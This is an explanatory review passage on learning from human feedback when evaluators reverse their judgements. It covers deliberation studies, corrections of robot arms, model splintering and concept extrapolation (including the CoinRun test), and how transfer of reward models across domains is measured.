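Compared with always predicting 50 per cent, the best method cut the error by 29 per cent on estimation but by only 10 per cent on fact-checking. With few considered judgements, the best methods still achieved about two-thirds of those improvements, so snap judgements can partly replace slower ones, although even the full improvements were small.

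People were often still unsure or wrong after several minutes, so the considered judgements in this data differ noticeably from the truth. Predicting those judgements by assigning certainty to the true answer did worse than always predicting 50 per cent.

These scores also give little evidence of how well a model could predict reversals. The researchers removed the person's snap judgement in 80 per cent of the test cases and always removed the intermediate one, so the methods had to rely mostly on what other people had said about the question. The nurse's developer would have an easier task, because her snap pick is always available.

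Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was unlikely to be a good testing ground, partly because snap and considered judgements were too similar. The considered judgements were significantly more accurate, but by less than the researchers had hoped. People often started at 50 per cent and became more confident in one direction after deliberation, while confident snap judgements were less likely to change, so there were probably few full reversals to learn from. The researchers recommended tasks that require people to do more research, and in which each extra bit of work slightly improves the answer.

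The researchers also couldn't distinguish real differences between people from noise. They had expected some people to be better at questions about science than about sport, for example. But half the participants answered five questions or fewer, and the researchers couldn't even rule out that the best two-thirds were all equally accurate. The data were therefore no use for learning where a particular person tends to go wrong, which is what the nurse's developer wants to know.

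The methods also failed to make use of the questions themselves. With fewer than 2,500 questions in each task, the language models of the time overfitted, learning quirks of the examples instead of general patterns. The most successful methods needed other people's answers to the same question, so they couldn't make a useful prediction about a question nobody had answered. Today's language models would interpret the questions far better and answer many of them correctly. Judging by the last row of the table, though, correct answers would not be enough. A model would also need to predict which questions mislead people, and which of those questions people can work out in a few minutes.

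### How much deliberation is enough?

Stopping after eight minutes with a search engine is arbitrary, because the nurse might reverse her judgement after five minutes and again after ten. Cailloux and Meinard (2019), in *A formal framework for deliberated judgment*, define the end point by arguments rather than time. In their framework, a person's deliberated judgement consists of the claims she could support with an argument that survives every counter-argument she would accept.

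For example, one answer advises the nurse to claim a relief on an inherited house because it lowers the bill. Then she learns that the legislature abolished the relief last year, and she accepts that this defeats the argument. Later she learns that the relief still applies to houses inherited before the change, as this one was, and she accepts that this defeats the objection. She can now make a longer argument, that the relief lowers the bill and its abolition doesn't affect this house.

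If no other argument would ever lead her to give up the longer argument, Cailloux and Meinard call it decisive. The claim it supports is then justifiable, and so belongs to her deliberated judgement. A claim is untenable if every argument for it is always defeated by a decisive argument. A developer who stopped the nurse after she had read about the abolition would have recorded a reversal in the wrong direction.

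Cailloux and Meinard allow a person's reaction to an argument to depend on her perspective, which includes her mood and the other arguments she has in mind. They count an argument as decisive only if no other argument defeats it in any perspective she could take. An argument is therefore not decisive if there is even one mood in which she would accept an objection to it.

The nurse's deliberated judgement can still be false, because it is justified by her own standards. If she accepts a bad argument and no reply would change her mind, its conclusion still counts as justified. Two contradictory claims can also both be justifiable, as when two equally credible forecasts disagree about whether it will rain tomorrow. The same may be true of the choice between a lawful tax scheme that risks an audit and an ordinary return that costs more. If so, her preference is underdefined, and switching from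 one to the other doesn't correct a mistake.

Nobody can observe a deliberated judgement directly, because that would mean having the person consider every possible perspective. Cailloux and Meinard therefore propose to test a model of it by arguing with her. If the model supports a claim and she accepts an objection to it, the model must produce a reply that she agrees defeats the objection. If she offers an argument for a claim that the model doesn't support, the model must produce an objection that she accepts. One failure shows that the model is wrong, although nobody could put every possible argument to her.

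Cailloux and Meinard prove that, under certain conditions, any model that meets this standard matches the nurse's deliberated judgement. She may waver about whether one argument defeats another only if some further argument would explain the wavering. She must accept repaired arguments, such as the longer one about the relief. Each argument can have only finitely many objections, and chains of objections can't go on forever or run in circles. Cailloux and Meinard later weaken these conditions, but the ban on circles points to a difficulty. If the nurse sometimes thinks that peace of mind defeats saving money and sometimes thinks the opposite, her arguments run in a circle and the proof doesn't apply.

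### Reversals that all go one way

*Directional Revision under Two-Horizon Deliberation* (Ertemel, 2026) works out when reversals have a consistent direction. Given its result, even if the nurse's reversals had one, a developer would have little reason to think that deliberation was bringing her closer to what she really wants.

The theory covers a person who chooses before and after something draws her attention to one of two considerations. In Ertemel's example, a household can replace a working car or keep it and give more to charity. The new car is better for the household's comfort now, while the donation is better according to its religious beliefs about the afterlife. The shift in attention changes only the emphasis on each consideration, not the facts, the options or how the options rank on each consideration.

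Ertemel then makes three assumptions. First, the person's choices at each stage follow a single ranking of the options, so she makes the same choice from a long list as she would by choosing from each part of it and then choosing among those picks. Second, before the change of emphasis, she never picks an option that is worse on one consideration and no better on the other. Third, whenever she reverses a choice between two options, the new choice is strictly better on the consideration that has gained emphasis.

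Every reversal therefore brings a gain on the emphasised consideration and a loss on the other. Suppose the nurse can choose a bold tax scheme that saves £3,000, a cautious one that saves £1,500 or an ordinary return that saves nothing, and that smaller savings carry a lower risk of an audit. As a developer's prompts increasingly emphasise audits, she may move from the bold scheme to the cautious one and then to the ordinary return. She may also stay where she is. But she can't return to an option she has abandoned, so with three options she can switch at most twice.

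A developer could test for this pattern. If the nurse did go back to the bold scheme, at least one of the assumptions would be false, though the test wouldn't show which. Ertemel's paper is purely theoretical. It excludes anything that changes a person's beliefs, so it doesn't cover the nurse's discovery that the legislature abolished a relief.

Ertemel doesn't presume that a revision corrects an error. The tax example shows why that is sensible, because the direction of the nurse's revision depends on the prompt. Prompts about audits push her towards the ordinary return, but she would move towards the bold scheme just as consistently if the prompts were about savings.

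Experiments on moral dilemmas haven't shown that deliberation dependably shifts judgements in one direction either. Many use the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one. An influential theory holds that intuition makes people refuse, while deliberation makes them more willing to save the five. *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* (Rehren, 2024) combined many experiments that had tried to make people think more or less, and found no significant overall effect on their answers. *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas* (Hashimoto, Maeda and Matsumura, 2022) found a change in the opposite direction to the theory among 119 Japanese students. The share willing to sacrifice one person was 52.9 per cent for intuitive answers, 43.7 per cent after deliberation and 37.0 per cent after a group discussion.

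What people think about during deliberation may matter more than whether they deliberate. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports on a study in which people became more sensitive to moral norms, but no more sensitive to consequences, after thinking about the reasons for their choices.

### Corrections, new mistakes and noise

The number of reversals can't show whether deliberation helped. Suppose 55 of the nurse's 100 snap judgements on tax are right. Reading the law might raise that to 80, or she might learn nothing from it and in effect guess again. If her errors on the two occasions are independent, these are the expected results:

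| | Right after deliberation | Mistakes corrected | Right picks spoiled | Total reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The law helps her | 80 | 36 | 11 | 47 |
| She guesses again | 55 | 25 | 25 | 50 |

She reverses slightly more often when deliberation is useless. In both rows, the reversals show that her snap judgements are unreliable, but they show which answer is better only in the first row. The developer needs some questions with known answers to find out which row describes her.

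People often change their answers to moral questions without being prompted to deliberate, and nobody has a list of correct answers to check those changes against. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) had 288 people rate the same six dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart, on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it". People gave a different rating the second time in 49 per cent of cases, and in 14 per cent they crossed from one side of the scale to the other. The rate of these reversals ranged from 8 per cent on one dilemma to 20 per cent on another. Rehren (2020) had found that changes of this kind were hard to explain as people changing their minds for a reason.

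If a nurse reverses 20 per cent of her moral judgements after a week of deliberation, a developer can't attribute all the reversals to deliberation, because some might have happened anyway. To estimate how many, the developer could ask a comparison group for snap judgements on the same cases twice, a week apart. Asking twice within a few minutes would probably give too low an estimate, because people remember their first answers.

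### Does reflection make judgements better?

The case for reflection is fairly good when a question has a definite answer. Evans and colleagues found that people became modestly more accurate with more time. In *Manipulating response times in the cognitive reflection test*, Bilancini, Boncinelli and Celadin (2024) found that a delay encouraged deliberation and time pressure hindered it on puzzles designed to have a tempting wrong answer. On puzzles like these, a person can check her first idea and see that it fails. The nurse can do the same with a tax question if she has the law in front of her and understands it.

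Moral reflection has no such check, and some people argue that it is more dangerous than instinct, because people can reason their way to almost any conclusion and instinct stops them from acting on the worst ones. Someone might arrive at a theory on which killing a whole class of people would bring about a golden age, while still feeling that killing so many people is wrong. A developer who always preferred people's considered judgements would train the assistant on the theory.

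Instinct is unreliable in unfamiliar situations because it developed in a narrow range of circumstances. Suppose a computer game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem to be sentient. The player might wonder whether it is acceptable to switch the game off, and whether it matters if she saves it first or ever intends to resume it. Nothing in her experience has prepared her instincts for these questions. Leaving the game on could also be a mistake, because if the creatures don't matter, it may be using resources that could do more good elsewhere.

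Each side is right about some cases. Instinct deserves most weight when the case resembles those that shaped it, as mass killing does. For the game, reflection may be unreliable, but instinct has even less basis. A developer could use each judgement to check the other and investigate any reversal. On tax, checking the law can settle the question. If the nurse's considered judgement endorses a serious harm that her snap judgement rejected, the developer could withhold both labels and ask more people to assess the arguments.

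### What makes people change their minds

Time alone may do very little to change people's judgements. In *The effects of explicit reasoning on moral judgements*, Corral and Rutchick (2023) ran four experiments with two versions of the trolley problem. In the switch version, a person can divert the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person instead of five. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push someone into its path, and people have stronger intuitions against doing that.

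Neither waiting two minutes before answering nor reasoning in support of the usual answer made a difference to participants' judgements. Reasoning against the usual answer led to less typical judgements, mostly in the switch version. The nurse's developer therefore can't turn her snap judgements into considered ones by making her wait, and may need to give her counter-arguments. But if she hears only arguments against her picks, she may abandon some good picks as well as bad ones. Where her intuition is strong, she may not change her mind at all, but that doesn't show that the intuition is right.

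People also change their minds without hearing any arguments. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, gave 2,159 people two dilemmas each from a pool of 135. The dilemmas came from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they were at fault in a personal conflict. Participants gave a verdict and a confidence rating, then saw how many forum users agreed and disagreed with them, how certain each side was, or both. A control group did an unrelated sorting task instead. Then everyone answered again.

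Chen and colleagues counted a judgement as weakened if the person changed their verdict or became less confident. This happened in 5.3 per cent of cases in the control group and 15.9 per cent among people who saw only how divided the forum was. Within the second group, judgements weakened in 27.3 per cent of cases among people who learned they were in the minority, compared with 7.9 per cent among those in the majority. Seeing the division of opinion also made some people more confident. Among those whose confidence could still rise, 25.9 per cent became more confident, compared with 8.6 per cent in the control group.

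Moving towards the majority can be reasonable, since other people's opinions are evidence if they formed them independently. But Chen and colleagues say clearly that their results don't show that the new judgements were better. Suppose a developer lets labellers see one another's picks before they give a considered judgement on tax. An accountant who learns that most people chose the firmer answer may lose confidence in a correct pick, and the developer would record the change as the product of deliberation. The shared bias that caused errors in the methods based on agreement would then distort the considered judgements too.

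When people saw both how opinion was divided and how certain each side was, the certainty of those who agreed with them still made them less likely to weaken in their view, but the certainty of those who disagreed had no clear effect of its own. This asymmetry could help a well-informed minority keep its view, but it could equally keep a mistake from being corrected.

An AI system could supply the counter-arguments instead. *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 153 people who had been through graduate admissions. The participants predicted whether applicants would get an offer, and the researchers picked cases on which both people and the AI did little better than chance. One group worked alone. Another saw the AI's prediction with a standard explanation of how each part of the application had affected it. People in a third group gave their own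 opinion of each part, compared it with the AI's and discussed the differences with the AI in a chat. The AI could also revise its opinion, and moved further towards the person's when the AI was uncertain and the person's argument was strong.

| | Standard explanation | Discussion with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 52.4% | 59.8% |
| Switched to the AI's prediction after disagreeing with it | 51% | 23% |
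| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 65% | 47% |

People who discussed the cases reversed their judgements less often than those who worked alone. They were also more accurate, though not significantly so. The AI was right only half the time, so switching to its prediction was no better than guessing at random, and discussion seems to have helped people notice weaknesses in its reasoning. With a more accurate AI, the same reluctance to switch might have made them less accurate. Everyone judged the same four applicants, so the results may not hold for other cases.

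A developer might also ask people to write down their reasons, but these may not be reliable proof that they have deliberated. In the choice-blindness experiment, people wrote reasons for answers they had rejected.

### Questions nobody can deliberate on

A developer can record a reversal only where a considered judgement was possible. The nurse needs time, evidence and enough background to understand what she finds. She has all three for a question about home-office expenses, where she can read published guidance, but may have none for one of the mathematical manuscripts that even experts couldn't follow. She is especially likely to lack something she needs in unfamiliar situations, so developers have the least data on reversals in the situations where they most want it.

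Weighting is the standard solution to part of this problem. Suppose the nurse deliberates on half of the short tax questions but only one in twenty of the long ones, because they take longer. If the developer chose those questions at random within each group, counting each long one ten times as heavily as each short one would restore the original mix. This works only if every kind of question could be chosen, because no weight can make up for kinds she never deliberates on.

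A subtler problem arises when she can try to deliberate but finds nothing useful. Suppose she reconsiders her snap judgements on 60 questions about ordinary deductions and reverses 24 of them (40 per cent). She also reconsiders 40 answers about a relief that became law last month. There is no guidance on it yet, so she mostly keeps her first answer and reverses only two (5 per cent). A model trained on these results would predict that her snap judgements are much less reliable on ordinary deductions than on the new relief, though the opposite may well be true.

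Evans and colleagues observe that snap and considered judgements will be very similar on questions that are very easy or very hard for a person. Recording confidence can help to separate the easy questions from the hard ones, because someone who knows she is stuck will stay close to 50 per cent. It won't help if she feels sure of an answer and has no way of finding out that it is wrong. A model could then correctly predict that she won't reverse her judgement, and her mistake would go into the training data with full weight.

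## How can corrections be extended to new cases?

Developers usually want a correction to improve more than the case it came from. How broadly they can apply it depends on how they interpret it.

Suppose a nurse is comparing two answers to a question about treating an ulcer on a swollen leg. One firmly recommends a tight compression bandage. The other is more hesitant and advises checking the circulation first, because compression can damage a leg with a poor blood supply. The nurse is in a hurry and picks the firm answer, but then she checks the guidance and switches to the other one.

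### Three things to learn from one correction

A system could learn the right answer to this question, a change to the reward, or a rule about when the nurse makes mistakes.

| What the system learns | On another wound question | On a tax question |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer here is to check the circulation first | Helps only if the question is nearly the same | No effect |
| Answers deserve a higher score if they check for danger before acting | Raises the score of any answer that does so | Raises the score of an answer that asks when the house was inherited before claiming a relief |
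| The nurse's quick picks of firm answers are often wrong | Lowers trust in those picks | Lowers trust in those picks, without showing which answer is better |

Learning only the right answer to one question is safe but doesn't help much with others. Changing the reward has the widest effect, because it applies to answers nobody has judged, but the developer has to guess which quality of the better answer mattered. The better answer was also more hesitant, and a reward model that learned to favour hesitancy would reward vague tax advice. The rule about the evaluator's mistakes only affects how the system interprets her own choices, so it doesn't help with questions she hasn't judged.

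*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) extends corrections to new situations in simulations of a robot that has to avoid side effects, such as breaking a vase while crossing a room. When a person replaces one of the robot's actions, the system labels the replacement acceptable in that situation and every other action unacceptable. A classifier trained on these labels then predicts which actions are harmful in situations without feedback, and the system sets penalties based on these predictions.

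These labels go beyond what the person has shown. If she steers the robot to the left of the vase, the system also rules out going to the right, which may be just as safe. Anand and Saisubramanian assume that people's feedback is accurate, so the system would extend a mistaken correction to similar situations as readily as a correct one.

### Carrying an error rate from wounds to tax

Suppose the nurse makes 100 quick picks on wound care and chooses the more confident answer 60 times. After checking, she reverses 20 of those 60. If her checked judgements are right, she is wrong a third of the time when she quickly picks the more confident answer.

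The developer also has 60 tax comparisons in which she picked the more confident answer. If her error rate is the same, 20 of these picks are mistakes, but the rate doesn't show which ones. Reversing 20 picks at random would, on average, correct about 7 mistakes and spoil about 13 good picks, leaving about 27 mistakes instead of 20.

The developer could still use the rate to decide how much weight to give her picks. If one answer is better by 1 and she picks it two times out of three, β is ln 2, or about 0.7. But this β is correct for tax only if she makes mistakes as often on tax as on wounds.

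| Mistakes in the 60 tax picks | Odds that a pick is right | Correct β | Result of using 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11 to 1 | 2.4 | Her picks count for too little |
| 20 | 2 to 1 | 0.7 | Her picks get the right weight |
| 45 | 1 to 3 | −1.1 | Her picks count in favour of the answer that is usually worse |

Both extremes are plausible. Confident answers may nearly always be right if the questions are about ordinary deductions, where the rules are clear, but they will mostly be wrong if most of them rely on the abolished relief.

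Twenty reversals out of 60 suggest a true error rate on wounds of roughly 23 to 46 per cent. More checks on wounds would narrow that range but wouldn't show whether it applies to tax. Having an accountant check 12 of the tax picks would be more useful. The expected number of mistakes among them is one, four or nine, depending on which row of the table is true, and even this small sample would usually be enough to tell which.

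The developer could also look for the reason behind the nurse's mistakes. If she mostly reversed her pick when the confident answer had skipped a safety check, the developer could look for skipped checks in the tax answers to find which of her picks to doubt. But someone would have to decide what counts as a skipped check on tax, and a developer who wants to extend the reward has to make the same decision.

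### Learning from a push

Robotics researchers have studied this problem with physical corrections. If someone doesn't like how a robot arm is moving, she can push it, and the push shows which way she wants it to go.

These systems describe a path by its features, such as how much of it passes over a laptop, and the reward is a weighted sum of those features. After a push, the standard method changes the weights as follows:

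new weights = old weights + α × (features of the corrected path − features of the original path)

α is the learning rate, which controls the size of the change. In an example from Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, a robot is carrying coffee and its user pushes it away from a laptop. There is a table nearby, so the push also moves the arm away from the table. Suppose the laptop feature falls by 0.6 and the table feature by 0.4. If both weights start at zero and α is 0.5, they become −0.3 and −0.2. The robot will now avoid both objects, though the user may want it to carry the coffee over the table.

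Losey and O'Malley's method also records how uncertain each weight is. It replaces α with a quantity called the Kalman gain, K, and updates the uncertainty, P, after every correction:

K = (P + M)Hᵀ[H(P + M)Hᵀ + N]⁻¹

new P = (I − KH)(P + M)

M allows for small changes in what the person wants, and N allows for imprecise pushes. H measures how much the features of her intended path would change if her preferences changed. With several features, these are all matrices, I is the identity matrix, and ᵀ means transpose.

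With a single feature and no change in preferences, K = PH/(H²P + N). Let P and N both be 1. If the laptop is in the robot's way, H might be 1, so K is 0.5 and the uncertainty halves. If the table is far from the path, H might be 0.1, so K is about 0.1 and the uncertainty only falls to 0.99. Later corrections can therefore still change the robot's estimate of the table preference.

The robot can use this uncertainty to choose a more informative starting position, such as one near the table, where the next correction should show whether the person wants it to avoid the table. When nobody is available to correct it, the robot can plan cautiously. Losey and O'Malley's planner takes the best estimate of the weights and alternatives one standard deviation away, and plans for the least favourable. If the laptop preference is well established but the table preference isn't, the robot avoids the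 table as well.

The experiments tested the learning method on simulated users. The task had 48 arrangements of the laptop, the table and the starting position, and the simulated user corrected one point on the path at a time. The robot learned faster when it tracked uncertainty than when it used the standard method. Choosing the arrangement helped most when the robot already had a good estimate of one preference but not the other.

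The method assumes that the robot and the person use the same features. The formula for the new P doesn't include the correction, so the uncertainty falls by the same amount whether or not laptops and tables can explain the push. If the user was pushing the arm away from a cat, the robot would become more certain of a wrong explanation.

### Corrections that no available reward explains

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) deals with corrections for something the robot's reward leaves out. In one example, a person pushes a robot arm away from her body, but the reward has no feature for distance from people. The push also happens to bring the arm closer to the table, and the reward does have a feature for distance from the table. Under the standard method, the robot learns to stay close to the table.

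Someone who wanted the arm nearer the table would have pushed it straight down. Bobu and colleagues therefore compare the effort of the actual push with the least effort that would have changed the known features by the same amount. They use the difference to estimate β:

β = k / (2 × (effort of the actual push − least effort needed))

k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push, and effort is the squared size of the push. For an arm with seven joints, k is 7. If the actual push took an effort of 10 and the most efficient one would have taken 9.5, β is 7. If the most efficient push would have taken only 3, β is 0.5.

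In earlier examples, a low β meant that the nurse was bad at choosing what she wanted. Here β is low because the robot's reward leaves out what the person cares about, even though she may know exactly what she wants and push accurately.

The researchers collected pushes whose purpose they knew and recorded which values of β were typical when the robot knew the relevant feature and when it didn't. From these they could estimate p, the probability that a new push concerns something the robot knows about. The weights then change as follows:

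new weights = old weights − α × w × (features of the corrected path − features of the original path)

w = pE / (pE + (1 − p)G)

The minus sign appears because these weights measure costs instead of rewards. E measures how well the new weights explain the corrected path, and G measures how well random variation around the robot's own path explains it. If p is 1, w is 1 and the robot learns as much as under the standard method. If p is 0, w is 0 and the weights don't change.

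The researchers first asked twelve people to push a seven-jointed robot arm carrying a cup to correct its distance from the table, its distance from the person or the angle of the cup. They then calculated what β would have been if the robot had known about different sets of features. β was significantly higher when the robot knew the feature the person was correcting. When it didn't, β was close to zero, but the pushes still changed the features it did know, so the standard method would have learned things nobody intended.

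In the main user study, 12 participants corrected the robot arm using both methods, without knowing how either worked. They did four tasks, and in only two of them did the robot's model include the feature they were correcting. The researchers measured regret, the difference in features between the ideal path and the one the robot took.

| | Result of the new method, compared with the standard one |
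|---|---|
| Regret when the robot didn't know the feature | Significantly lower (p = 0.001) |
| Regret when the robot knew the feature | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) |
| Participants' ratings of unintended learning | Significantly better (p = 0.0046) |
| Ratings of task completion | No significant difference (p = 0.348) |
| Ratings of the robot's understanding of the task | No significant difference (p = 0.46) |

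This is good evidence that the method prevents some unintended learning. But the study had only 12 participants, ten with technical backgrounds, so it can't rule out that the method performs slightly worse when the robot already knows the feature. The method also doesn't teach the robot the missing feature, so the reward still leaves out what the person wanted.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) gives a later, more general version that also works when people demonstrate a whole task. It assigns a probability to every combination of weights and β, multiplies each probability by how likely the person's input would be under that combination, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If no set of weights explains the input well, the probability shifts towards low values of β.

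Bobu and colleagues describe a basic limit of this approach. A person may want something that none of the robot's possible rewards captures, yet one of those rewards may still explain her correction fairly well. The robot will then treat the remaining mismatch as slight noise. This becomes more likely as the range of possible rewards grows. The only remedy Bobu and colleagues offer is much more input, until no single reward can explain all of it.

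For a language model, the usual problem is that too many rewards explain a correction, because reward models for language can represent an enormous range of rewards. Rewards for hesitancy, greater length or mentioning circulation would each explain the nurse's correction on the leg ulcer. Her click also takes the same effort whatever she means by it, so a developer can't work out her meaning by comparing it with an easier correction.

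### When a concept comes apart

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the paper showing that behaviour alone can't separate preferences from mistakes, has studied what happens when several explanations match on old cases but differ on new ones. He calls a change "model splintering" when it breaks the concepts people used to form a goal or judgement.

*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer that Armstrong co-wrote, illustrates this with the concept of death. Doctors once defined death as the heart stopping, which worked because people whose hearts stopped also became permanently unresponsive and their brains began to decay. Then surgeons learned to transplant hearts, and some people whose hearts had stopped were walking around the next day. A police AI using the old definition would arrest the surgeons. In this account, most human concepts are labels for features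 that usually occur together, and a concept splinters when those features separate.

The features that make an answer careful in the nurse's eyes could appear together in answers about wounds but separately in answers about tax. Suppose the careful wound answers she has seen all check for danger, admit doubt and suggest seeing a professional. Rewarding any one of these features would have produced the same choices. On tax, one answer might check the date of the inheritance but express no doubt, while another expresses a lot of doubt and gets the law wrong.

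A reward has splintered, roughly, when several natural ways of expressing it in terms of the new features disagree about cases the system may meet. Adding more detailed features doesn't always cause this. If a system that sorts red objects from blue ones learns to recognize reddish purple and bluish purple, the old reward still has one obvious extension as long as each shade appears on only one type of object.

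"Concept extrapolation" is Armstrong's term for extending a concept across such a break while keeping as much of its meaning as possible. Sometimes only one extension is sensible. In the 2022 AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he says that a car painted a new colour is obviously still a car. But the everyday idea of temperature can be extended in at least two ways, to the physicist's quantity or to the feeling of being hot or cold.

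### Is splintering different from distribution shift?

Franklin and colleagues describe splintering as a variation on distribution shift. One commenter on Armstrong's early work objected that the two are separate problems. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on black cats and white dogs, and it learns to tell them apart by colour. A white cat is outside the range of its training data, but the classifier still uses the same features. Splintering, as the commenter understood it, happens when a learning system changes its model of the world.

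Armstrong asked why the difference mattered, since a method for dealing with one problem might also work for the other. The commenter replied that it mattered for prevention. A developer could reduce distribution shift by controlling the system's surroundings or detecting when they change, but might have to redesign the learning system to prevent splintering. The commenter agreed that the same responses might work once either problem had occurred. Armstrong said he was mainly interested in what a system could do for itself when it seemed to be in unfamiliar conditions, preferably without anyone having to switch it off.

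In the AXRP interview, he places both problems on a continuum from the repainted car to a complete change in how a system represents the world. That seems reasonable for deciding what to do next, because the classifier given a white cat and the reward model given a tax answer both need a way to select the right rule from several. It doesn't address the commenter's point about prevention.

The commenter also doubted that any measure of uncertainty would catch every dangerous case in advance. Armstrong replied that detection was a matter of degree and only one part of the process he wanted to automate.

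### Generating several extensions

Suppose a developer trains an image classifier on photographs of huskies and lions. All the huskies are white and stand on snow, and all the lions are brown and stand on dry grass. The classifier could learn to separate the photographs by colour, landscape or animal, and any of these features would give it a perfect score on these photographs. Concept extrapolation would produce a classifier for each feature and then choose between them.

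| New photograph | By colour | By landscape | By animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| White husky on grass | Husky | Lion | Husky |
| Brown husky on snow | Lion | Husky | Husky |
| Brown husky on grass | Lion | Lion | Husky |

The system can detect that the rules give different answers on these photographs without having labels for them. It can then have a person label the most useful one. If she labels the first photograph a husky, that eliminates the landscape rule but leaves the colour and animal rules. If she labels the third a husky, only the animal rule is left.

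New cases also help limit the number of rules. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong describes images of either two zeros or two ones, stacked vertically. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a computer could use any of hundreds of curves and edges. New images with a zero above a one would show that the top and bottom digits can vary separately. If the left and right halves of a digit never vary separately, the computer doesn't need to treat them as different features.

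Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) developed a similar method in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. Their system learns several rules that fit the labelled examples but make different predictions on new, unlabelled ones, then picks a rule using extra information, such as labels for a few of the new cases. They tested it on image and text datasets that they had altered so that a misleading feature correctly predicted every training label. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, also look for several concepts that fit the training data but differ on new inputs.

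Producing different rules doesn't guarantee that one of them is the rule people want. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) measures how misleading a rule is by the share of cases it labels correctly. The colour rule scores 1 on the original photographs, and would score 0.5 on new ones if colour had nothing to do with the animal. In experiments on two standard image datasets, using the second-best learning algorithm instead of the best lowered accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. The best algorithm also depended on which unlabelled examples were available. Producing more rules didn't solve these problems, according to the paper, so a developer can't generate hundreds and expect the right one to be among them.

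### A test in a computer game

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested concept extrapolation on a platform game whose only reward comes from collecting a coin. During training the coin was always at the right end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. The researchers then moved the coin to random positions and stopped giving any reward.

Their method, ACE, recorded images from 50 of the new levels and compared them with rewarded and unrewarded images from training. It produced two possible rewards, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. In the "prudent" version, the agent pursued the average of the two. In the other version, a person looked at an example of success under each reward and chose the correct reward. The agent then trained on the new levels using that reward. The researchers tested the agents on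 50,000 levels.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right, sometimes jumping, at random | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both rewards | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person chose the reward | 71.70% |

An agent that heads right will often hit the coin by accident, which explains the high score in the first row. Standard training added less than 4 percentage points to that score, while the version of ACE with a human choice added about 16. In one level, the agent trained with that version turned back for a coin, while the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

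The choice identified the correct reward without giving the system any new reward data. But that agent also practised for 100,000 steps on the new kind of level and the standard agent didn't, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. A fairer comparison would have given the standard agent the same practice, with a reward for moving to the right. The algorithm was also proprietary, which made the result hard for others to check. The game had only two plausible goals, and both were easy to show in a picture.

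### Choosing between the extensions

The person choosing the reward in the game only had to recognise a coin. Another reader of Armstrong's work wondered how a system would ask about an abstract concept that developers can't interpret, since it couldn't just show someone a few pictures. A system motivated to find out what the person wanted might work out how to ask, but then the safety check would depend on the motivation it was supposed to test.

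The nurse's correction could have been about checking for danger or about sounding hesitant. To find out which, the developer could show her a firm tax answer that checks the date of the inheritance and a hesitant one that doesn't. She can say which quality she had in mind without knowing any tax law, because the developer is asking about her own reason for the correction.

She couldn't help the developer choose between the rewards "follows the current law" and "follows the law as most people remember it". Telling them apart requires comparing an answer that reflects a change in the law with one that doesn't. She hasn't heard about the change, so the developer would need to ask an accountant. When a preference is underdefined, even the right person has no existing answer to give.

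When it isn't clear which extension is correct, the system can act cautiously, for example by averaging the possible rewards. This worked fairly well in the game, because an agent can collect a coin on its way to the right. It would work less well on tax questions if one reward favoured claiming a relief and the other not claiming it, because no answer could score well on both.

Once someone has chosen an extension, the developer still has to teach it to the reward model. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) does this with ties, pairs of answers that are equally good but differ in some misleading quality. If the nurse says that hesitancy wasn't the reason for the correction, the developer could pair a hesitant answer with a firm version of the same advice and train the reward model to score them equally.

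The method selects the ties it predicts will most reduce the model's reliance on the misleading quality. In tests where that quality pointed to the right answer in training and the wrong one afterwards, selected ties gave higher accuracy than random ones, and fewer were needed. These tests used fully or partly controlled data and started from an existing pool of ties. In practice, a developer would have to check that rewriting an answer in a firmer tone hadn't changed the advice. The nurse could probably check that even for tax advice, because she would only have to compare two versions of the same answer.

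## Do learned corrections hold outside familiar contexts?

A developer who has corrected a reward model with a nurse's help on wound questions can't rely on her to check whether the correction also works on tax questions. Comparing the model's judgments with hers would only show whether it shares her mistakes. Researchers instead use test cases that would be hard for the person giving feedback but whose answers someone else knows.

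In the nurse's case, the developer would train the reward model on her wound comparisons and have an accountant label 500 tax comparisons. The developer would keep the accountant's labels out of the training data, so the model's accuracy on them would show how much of what it learned from wounds carries over to tax.

Suppose the model gets 70 per cent of the tax comparisons right. To interpret that figure, the developer needs to know how well the model did before any training, and how well it does when trained on tax comparisons with correct labels. If training on correct tax labels also gives only 70 per cent, the model may lack enough knowledge of tax law, and the score can't be blamed on the wound training. Now suppose the untrained model gets 60 per cent, the version trained on correct tax labels gets 90, and the nurse gets 65. The measures used in three well-known studies would give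 this result different scores.

| Study | Formula | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Hase and colleagues | (70 − 60) / (90 − 60) | 33% |
| Burns and colleagues | (70 − 65) / (90 − 65) | 20% |
| Clymer and colleagues | (70 − 60) / 90 | 11%, out of a possible 33% |

Percentages from different studies are therefore not directly comparable.

### What reward models learned instead

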